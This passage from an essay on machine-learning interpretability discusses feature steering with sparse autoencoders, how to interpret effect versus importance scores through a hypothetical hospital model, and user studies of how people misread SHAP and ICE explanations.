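Ahmad and colleagues' slope describes a feature's effect more completely than a single removal does, because it has a direction, a unit and a range over which it holds. Removing a feature by setting it to zero or to its average changes it by a different amount in each text, so two features with the same score may have been changed by different amounts.

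### Describing the input and changing the output

People usually name an internal feature after the texts that activate it most. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this goes wrong. The feature is active in sentences about competition in business and finance, but strengthening it makes the model write about war. You need both facts to understand the feature, because it promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

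To test descriptions against outputs, researchers strengthened a feature, let the model write, and asked a second language model which of three sets of texts matched the feature's description. The other two sets came from strengthening other features. For one group of features in Google's Gemma-2 model, descriptions based on activating texts passed 49% of the time and descriptions based on promoted words 55–57%, compared with 33% for guessing. Descriptions based on activating texts usually did better on a test of which new texts would activate the feature. Combining both kinds generally worked best on both tests.

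Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give each feature a score for each role. They first list the 20 words that the feature's direction would promote if it fed straight into the output. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating words that are on this list. For the output score, they strengthen the feature strongly while the model reads "In my experience," and see whether the listed words become more likely:

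output score = P(after) − P(before), where P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The rank and probability are those of the highest-ranked word on the list.

One study scored 100 random features from every layer of two sizes of Gemma-2. Features in early layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, and in late layers the reverse was true. Few features scored high on both. One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Strengthening it had no useful effect, and eventually the model started repeating "school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and strengthening it produced fluent sentences about hair.

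Steering means strengthening a feature to push a model's text towards a concept. Steered texts of up to 20 words contained an average of 0.5–0.6 listed words without feature selection, and 1.1–1.4 when only features with an output score of at least 0.9 were used. Selecting the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Part of the gain comes from avoiding early layers, since late-layer features without further selection already averaged about 0.8. The test is also somewhat circular, because the output score and the success measure both count words from the same list.

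A fairer test is AxBench, a benchmark on which a separate language model judges whether the text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. The creators of AxBench had reported low scores for steering with sparse autoencoders:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Sparse autoencoder, Arad and colleagues' run, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
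| Sparse autoencoder, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues report is relative to the first row. Scores were 86% higher in layer 20 and 21% higher in layer 31 than in their own run without selection. The benchmark pairs each concept with one feature, so dropping a feature also drops its concept, and the average with selection covers fewer concepts than the other averages. Selection still seems to help, but simply asking the model works about twice as well.

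### Do rankings predict interventions?

Many rankings of internal features rely on association, such as the correlation between a feature's activation and a certain answer. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared such rankings with interventions in four language models. For "In Turkey, people commonly speak", one model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Switching off the feature that ranked first barely changed that probability, while switching off the one that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing the overall results, which point the same way. When they switched off single features, slope-based estimates had the right sign in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for predictions from a regression on the feature's activation.

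The second range is worse than a coin toss mainly because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. The regression uses only the last word of the text, where many of the features are never active. But an association can misstate a feature's effect even with the right data. In their simplest example, a model receives the same number twice and uses only the second copy, much as the hospital model uses age and ignores year of birth. A regression on the first copy still gives a slope of 1. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found, across several tasks and steering methods, that the features with the highest statistical scores weren't the best for steering.

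A ranking by absolute size can still help predict effects. Guo and colleagues checked how often each score ranked the feature with the largest response to steering first. The absolute size of the slope-based estimate did so in 16 of 28 cases, an importance score based on association in 3, and the regression coefficient in 1. A ranking can therefore be a good guide to an intervention if it comes from the same intervention, but pushing the output in a particular direction also requires the sign.

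The slope-based estimates also became less accurate as the intervention grew stronger. They were almost exact for small changes, and nearly always had the right sign when the change was as large as the feature's highest observed activation. At five times that strength, the response differed from the estimate by more than half for most features. Arad and colleagues' output score avoids this problem by making a large change and observing the result, but it requires a separate model run for each feature.

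## Whether the purpose decides the reading

A researcher looking for a circuit uses only the size of each internal feature's effect, while an engineer who wants to steer the model also needs the sign. This suggests that the right way to read a number depends on what someone wants it for. As an argument, the thesis goes like this:

1. People use an explanation to answer a question.
2. The question fixes which change to consider, in which population, and what counts as mattering.
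3. The same number can answer more than one question.
4. The purpose therefore settles how to read the number.

Other researchers already accept parts of this thesis. Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery*, write that interpretations are specific to a field, a problem and an audience. König (2023), in *If Interpretability Is the Answer, What Is the Question?*, argues that interpretability cannot be defined because the word covers several incompatible goals, such as showing rejected applicants how to reverse a decision and learning about the world from data. He wants researchers to separate these goals and use each one to decide which quantity to estimate. His advice is about choosing a quantity, whereas the thesis is about how to read a number one already has.

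### Four questions about the hospital model

Suppose four people each have a question about the hospital model.

| Who asks | Question | What to compute | Answer | What would mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | What would change my prediction? | Forward differences for this patient | 10 days less without the complication, 1 day less per unit off the code | Shapley values |
| Auditor | Does the model use the code at all? | Change in the prediction when only the code changes | Yes, 1 day per unit | Permutation importance on new patients |
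| Engineer | Which column can I drop? | Change in loss after retraining without it | The code, since the loss falls by 1 | Variance contributions |
| Researcher | What makes stays longer? | Effects on the actual stay | The model alone can't show this | Any score computed from the model alone |

The 70-year-old patient with the complication and a code of −1 has a predicted stay of 25 days. The Shapley values are 9.9 days for the complication, 4 for age and −1 for the code. Age adds 4 days, but the patient can't change it. Lowering the code by another unit would take another day off the prediction, even though its Shapley value is already negative. It would not shorten the actual stay, so whether the code is worth mentioning depends on what the patient wants. It would matter, for example, if an insurer paid according to the prediction.

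The auditor can show that the model reacts to the code with one pair of records that differ only in the code and get different predictions. The permutation importance of 0 would hide this reaction, and in another model an average effect near zero could hide it too. Showing that a model doesn't react to the code is harder, because an auditor who can't read the formula can't rule out a reaction in some rare kind of record that nobody has tried.

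If the engineer went by variance contributions, they would drop the complication, which scores 0.99 to the code's 1. That would raise the loss by 0.99, whereas dropping the code would lower it by 1. Going by coefficients would be worse still, since age has the smallest coefficient but dropping it would raise the loss the most. Even the change in loss may not settle the choice, because dropping the complication adds little to the average loss but gives one patient in 100 a prediction 9.9 days too short. An engineer worried about those patients needs a standard other than average loss.

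The researcher is in the worst position, because the formula doesn't show which coefficients match the true expected stay. The ones for the complication and age do, but the one for the code doesn't. Importance scores are even less help, since they don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction.

### How much a question fixes

These four questions are more definite than most. Some people look at an explanation with no question in mind, and Allen and colleagues list exploring data among the reasons for making models interpretable. This is only a minor problem for the thesis, because someone can explore a chart without a question but needs one to conclude anything from it.

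Vague questions are a bigger problem. Suppose a manager wants to know which feature matters most for planning beds. That purpose fixes the population but not what counts as mattering, because several standards fit it. If the manager cares about the spread of predicted stays, age comes first with 89% of the variance and the complication comes last. If the manager cares about very long stays, the complication matters much more, because about three quarters of the patients with a predicted stay above 25 days have it, compared with only about a fifth of those above 20 days.

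Sensitivity analysts deal with this by choosing a setting, which, as Scholbeck and colleagues explain, also justifies the choice of method. IMMM-SFA's *Sensitivity Analysis*, part of an online textbook, lists factor prioritisation (finding the inputs that matter most), factor fixing (finding those the analyst can hold constant) and factor mapping (finding those that lead to outputs in a particular region, such as stays above 25 days). *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis* describes further uses, including deciding which new data would reduce uncertainty the most.

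Prioritisation and fixing require different scores. In Herbinger and colleagues' example, where the opposite effects of x₁ cancel out, x₁ has a Sobol index of 0 and a total index of 90%, while x₃ has a Sobol index of 10%. An analyst who can measure only one input should choose x₃ and can call x₁ unimportant, because learning x₁ alone would not reduce the variance on average. That description would be false for an analyst looking for inputs to hold constant, who can't choose x₁ because 90% of the variance depends on it.

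A well-chosen setting can also rule out a quantity that looks natural. In *Sensitivity Analysis in Practice*, Saltelli, Tarantola and colleagues (2004) describe an investor who holds 100, 500 and 1,000 items of three portfolios. The return per item averages zero in each, with standard deviations of 4, 2 and 1 euros. The slope of the total return with respect to each portfolio's return is the number of items held, so the third portfolio ranks first, although it is the least volatile. This result seems wrong to Saltelli and colleagues because they want to know where the risk comes from. They multiply each slope by the portfolio's standard deviation and divide by the standard deviation of the total return, which gives 0.27, 0.68 and 0.68, so the second and third portfolios tie.

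The slopes would be right for an investor who asks what happens if every item in a portfolio returns one euro more. This supports the premise that a precise enough question fixes what counts as mattering. But Saltelli and colleagues compute a different quantity to measure risk, rather than reading the slopes as measures of it. This choice fits König's advice better than it fits the thesis.

### Three goals and a COVID model

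Machine learning has its own version of settings. In the Munich lecture by SLDS LMU, these are interpretation goals: is a feature causal for the prediction, is it informative about the outcome, and does the model need it? The lecture illustrates them with a model that predicts a person's COVID risk from their contacts, trust, vaccination, a test and a column of noise:

- An overfitted model uses the noise. Changing the noise changes the predicted risk, but the noise contains no information about the actual risk.
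- Contacts contain information about the risk, but an underfitted model may ignore them. Changing the number of contacts then has no effect on the prediction.
- Trust is informative if it goes with vaccination. But only vaccination has a direct connection to the risk, so trust adds nothing for someone who already knows whether the person is vaccinated.

The hospital's auditor wants to know whether the code causally affects the prediction, and the engineer wants to know whether the model needs a column. Someone designing a questionnaire with room for one item would want to know whether a feature is informative by itself, and trust might be such a feature.

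When the goal is to find out whether a feature is needed, the lecture compares how well one can predict the outcome with and without it. This is easy to misread as a question about the fitted model, but the lecture notes that a model may rely on a feature that others could replace. For example, the hospital model relies on age even when the data also includes the year of birth, which could replace it.

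None of the three goals covers the researcher's question about what lengthens stays. According to the slides, a feature can be causal for the prediction without being causal for the outcome. If a model uses a symptom to diagnose a disease, changing the symptom in a patient's record changes the predicted diagnosis, but treating the symptom doesn't cure the disease. Similarly, changing a COVID test result from positive to negative would lower the predicted risk without curing the infection.

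Whether this is a problem depends on the question. A patient who asks why the computer flagged them needs to know about the symptom, while a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know about the disease. The effect on the prediction is the same number for both, but only the patient can use it to answer their question.

### From a model to the world

To claim that something lengthens stays, a researcher must first infer an association in the data from the model, and then infer a cause from the association. König proposes formal interpretation rules for inferring aspects of the model or the data from explanations. For loss-based importance scores, the conditions for these inferences are probably stricter than most users expect.

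The researcher first has to say whether they mean a feature's association with the target by itself or given the other features, because no single score can show both. Year of birth, for example, is informative by itself but adds nothing when the data already includes age. Training a model on one feature alone shows whether that feature is informative by itself, and retraining the full model without it shows whether it adds anything to the others.

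Permutation importance can be above zero even if a feature is not informative in either sense. Suppose the hospital's data includes each patient's locker number twice, and the model adds half of the first copy and subtracts half of the second. The two terms cancel for every real patient, but shuffling the first copy stops them from cancelling. If the locker numbers have a variance of 9, the loss rises by 4.5, so the locker number ranks above the complication, which scores 1.98.

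Retraining avoids this problem, but both models have to be close to the best possible. The code scores −1 instead of 0 only because the original model was overfitted. A feature can also score zero and still be informative. Suppose patients who arrive on a Friday stay as long as others on average, but some leave before the weekend while the rest wait until after it. Knowing the day of arrival would help the hospital judge how uncertain the length of a stay is, but it can't improve a prediction of the average, so the day's importance under squared loss is zero. Finally, the researcher should report how uncertain these scores are.

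Even a real association may not be causal. König gives the example of mosquitoes, which reduce a region's income from tourism but are most common when that income is highest, because both depend on the season. *cc-Shapley* (2026) analyses a less familiar source of wrong signs, in which the outcome and a second variable both influence a third. For example, an infection and coffee could both raise a patient's pulse. A model that predicts the severity of the infection from pulse and coffee will lower its prediction for patients who drank a lot of coffee, because coffee accounts for part of their raised pulse. Coffee then gets a negative contribution for these patients, although it doesn't make the infection milder. The paper notes that a feature that really does lower the outcome can also have a negative score, so the reader has to know the causes already to tell the two cases apart.

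Sarpong and Commey mention work by Janzing and others on when an attribution has a causal interpretation. The model must be a fair approximation of the expected outcome given the features, and the user must have correctly specified which variables cause which. These are strong conditions, and meeting the second requires knowing much of what the researcher wanted to find out.

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5% treated explanations of a model as evidence about the data. One of these papers used SHAP to infer which smartphone features customers prefer. Wang and colleagues distinguish claims about direction from claims about strength, which roughly correspond to effect and importance.

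They then tested both kinds of claim on simulated data, where they knew the true relationships. The explanations often looked reasonable on average, but some were far off, even for models that predicted well. The main reason was correlation between features. Equally accurate models could also have quite different explanations. Explanations that agreed across these models were more likely to match the truth, especially about strength. Agreement between the models' predictions was less informative.

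This gives researchers a practical check, but it probably wouldn't catch the symptom problem. If a symptom is a good predictor, most accurate models will use it, so their explanations will agree. Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses and then testing them with more rigorous methods.

### Can a purpose change what a number means?

The remaining premise is that people can use one number to answer several questions. In the hospital model, for example, age's variance contribution is 16, the loss rises by 16 if the hospital retrains without age, and age's SAGE value is 16. The manager, the engineer and someone who wants to divide up the model's predictive power could therefore all use the same figure.

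But these three quantities agree only because the features are independent and the model is right about age. For the code, they are 1, −1 and −1. If we add year of birth to the data, the increase in error from retraining without age falls to 0, while age's variance contribution, with the other features held fixed, is still 16. Whether one number can stand in for another depends on facts like these about the data and the model, not on what someone wants to know.

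The main objection to the thesis is that the definition of a quantity fixes what it measures. The permutation importance of age is 32 squared days for the patient, the auditor, the engineer and the researcher. A purpose can be a reason to compute this quantity or a different one, but it can't change what either one measures.

Some readings are also false for every purpose. Permutation importance does not show the direction of an effect, so a doctor would be wrong to take the complication's score of 1.98 as evidence that the complication lengthens stays. Sarpong and Commey found claims in published papers, based on attributions, that one feature is more important than another for the underlying phenomenon. They point out that no standard attribution method supports such claims without strong additional assumptions.

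If the purpose of an explanation decided how to read a SHAP value, some mistaken readings would be correct. The business researchers in Wang and colleagues' review wanted to learn about customers, so they would have been right to read a SHAP value as a fact about customers.

A defender of the thesis can reply that "reading" a number means drawing a conclusion from it as well as knowing what it means. The definition settles the meaning, but the conclusion depends on the question being asked. The code's variance contribution of 1 is enough for the auditor to conclude that the model uses the code, but the engineer also needs the true outcomes to judge whether the code is worth keeping. The number means the same to both of them, but their purposes determine what each has to check before acting on it.

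The defender can add that people often have only the word "importance", without a definition. Authors disagree about what it means, so a chart titled "Feature importance" may leave readers free to choose a meaning that suits them. This part of the reply is weaker, because someone computed the chart with a particular method, and readers who don't know which one should find out.

The objection therefore defeats the thesis as stated, but a narrower version holds. The purpose decides which quantity to compute, for which cases and against which reference value. After that, the number's definition and the facts about the model and the data determine which statements about it are true, and the purpose decides only which of those are relevant. Both uses of an internal feature's effect are legitimate because its definition includes both size and sign. Permutation importance can't be read in two such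 ways. Similarly, Parr and colleagues use different calculations for business insight and model building, rather than reading one score in two ways.

Even the narrower version implies that a report should name the question and the quantity together, and that a reader with a new question should usually compute a new number.

### How people read explanations

People often read more into a number than its definition supports. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists explore census data on incomes. Each participant had a trained model and one of two tools, either SHAP or an additive model whose curves one can plot directly. The researchers had planted six common problems. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of them but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

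Two of the planted problems relate to effects and importance. The researchers had replaced the age of some high earners with 38, the average age, so the predicted income jumped at that age. Four of the 11 participants noticed something was wrong. One who didn't said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The data also included education twice, which makes each copy look less important, and only three participants noticed that.

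Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half of them saw charts with rearranged feature names, which made the features that contributed least appear most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they didn't rate it as significantly less ready for use. Across the whole survey, only 18.3% gave the model a low readiness rating. These results show that people trusted charts too easily, but they are less direct evidence that people confused effects with importance, since most of the tasks tested other things.

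Later work supports this. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several studies in which practitioners and members of the public misused such tools or trusted them too much. Experience doesn't seem to help much. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) gave 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists SHAP charts for a model of survival on the *Titanic*, then asked them ten multiple-choice questions. The novices answered 80.9% correctly and the experts 74.2%, and both groups' average confidence was about 6 out of 7.

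With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance. Naqvi and colleagues attribute the difference to working style, since the novices studied the charts thoroughly while the experts skimmed them and relied more on their own hypotheses. All the participants were between 21 and 30, so the study can't show how people with decades of experience would do.

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) is the study most relevant to the confusion between effect and importance. The researchers interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Participants saw three explanations of one decision: SHAP contributions, changes that would lead to a different decision, and ICE curves. The researchers asked them for some information that each explanation contained and some that it didn't.

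Participants generally read the information correctly when it was there. When it wasn't, they often assumed something about how the explanation worked and inferred an answer from that. For example, some treated the appearance of an ICE curve as evidence of the feature's importance, and so read an effect as an importance. The paper also describes the opposite error, where someone sees that a feature contributed negatively and concludes that increasing it would improve the outcome. People who make either error have a clear purpose, which leads them to read the number as an answer to their own question.

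Giving people more explanations did not reliably correct these errors, whether through a dashboard or through a chatbot that chose an explanation to match each question. Xuan and colleagues suggest that a new explanation can answer the next question without correcting the earlier misreading. They therefore built a chatbot that first points out what the current explanation can't show and why the user's inference doesn't follow, and then offers an explanation that contains the answer. In an online test with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved their ability to recognise when an explanation didn't contain the information they wanted, for both SHAP contributions and ICE curves.
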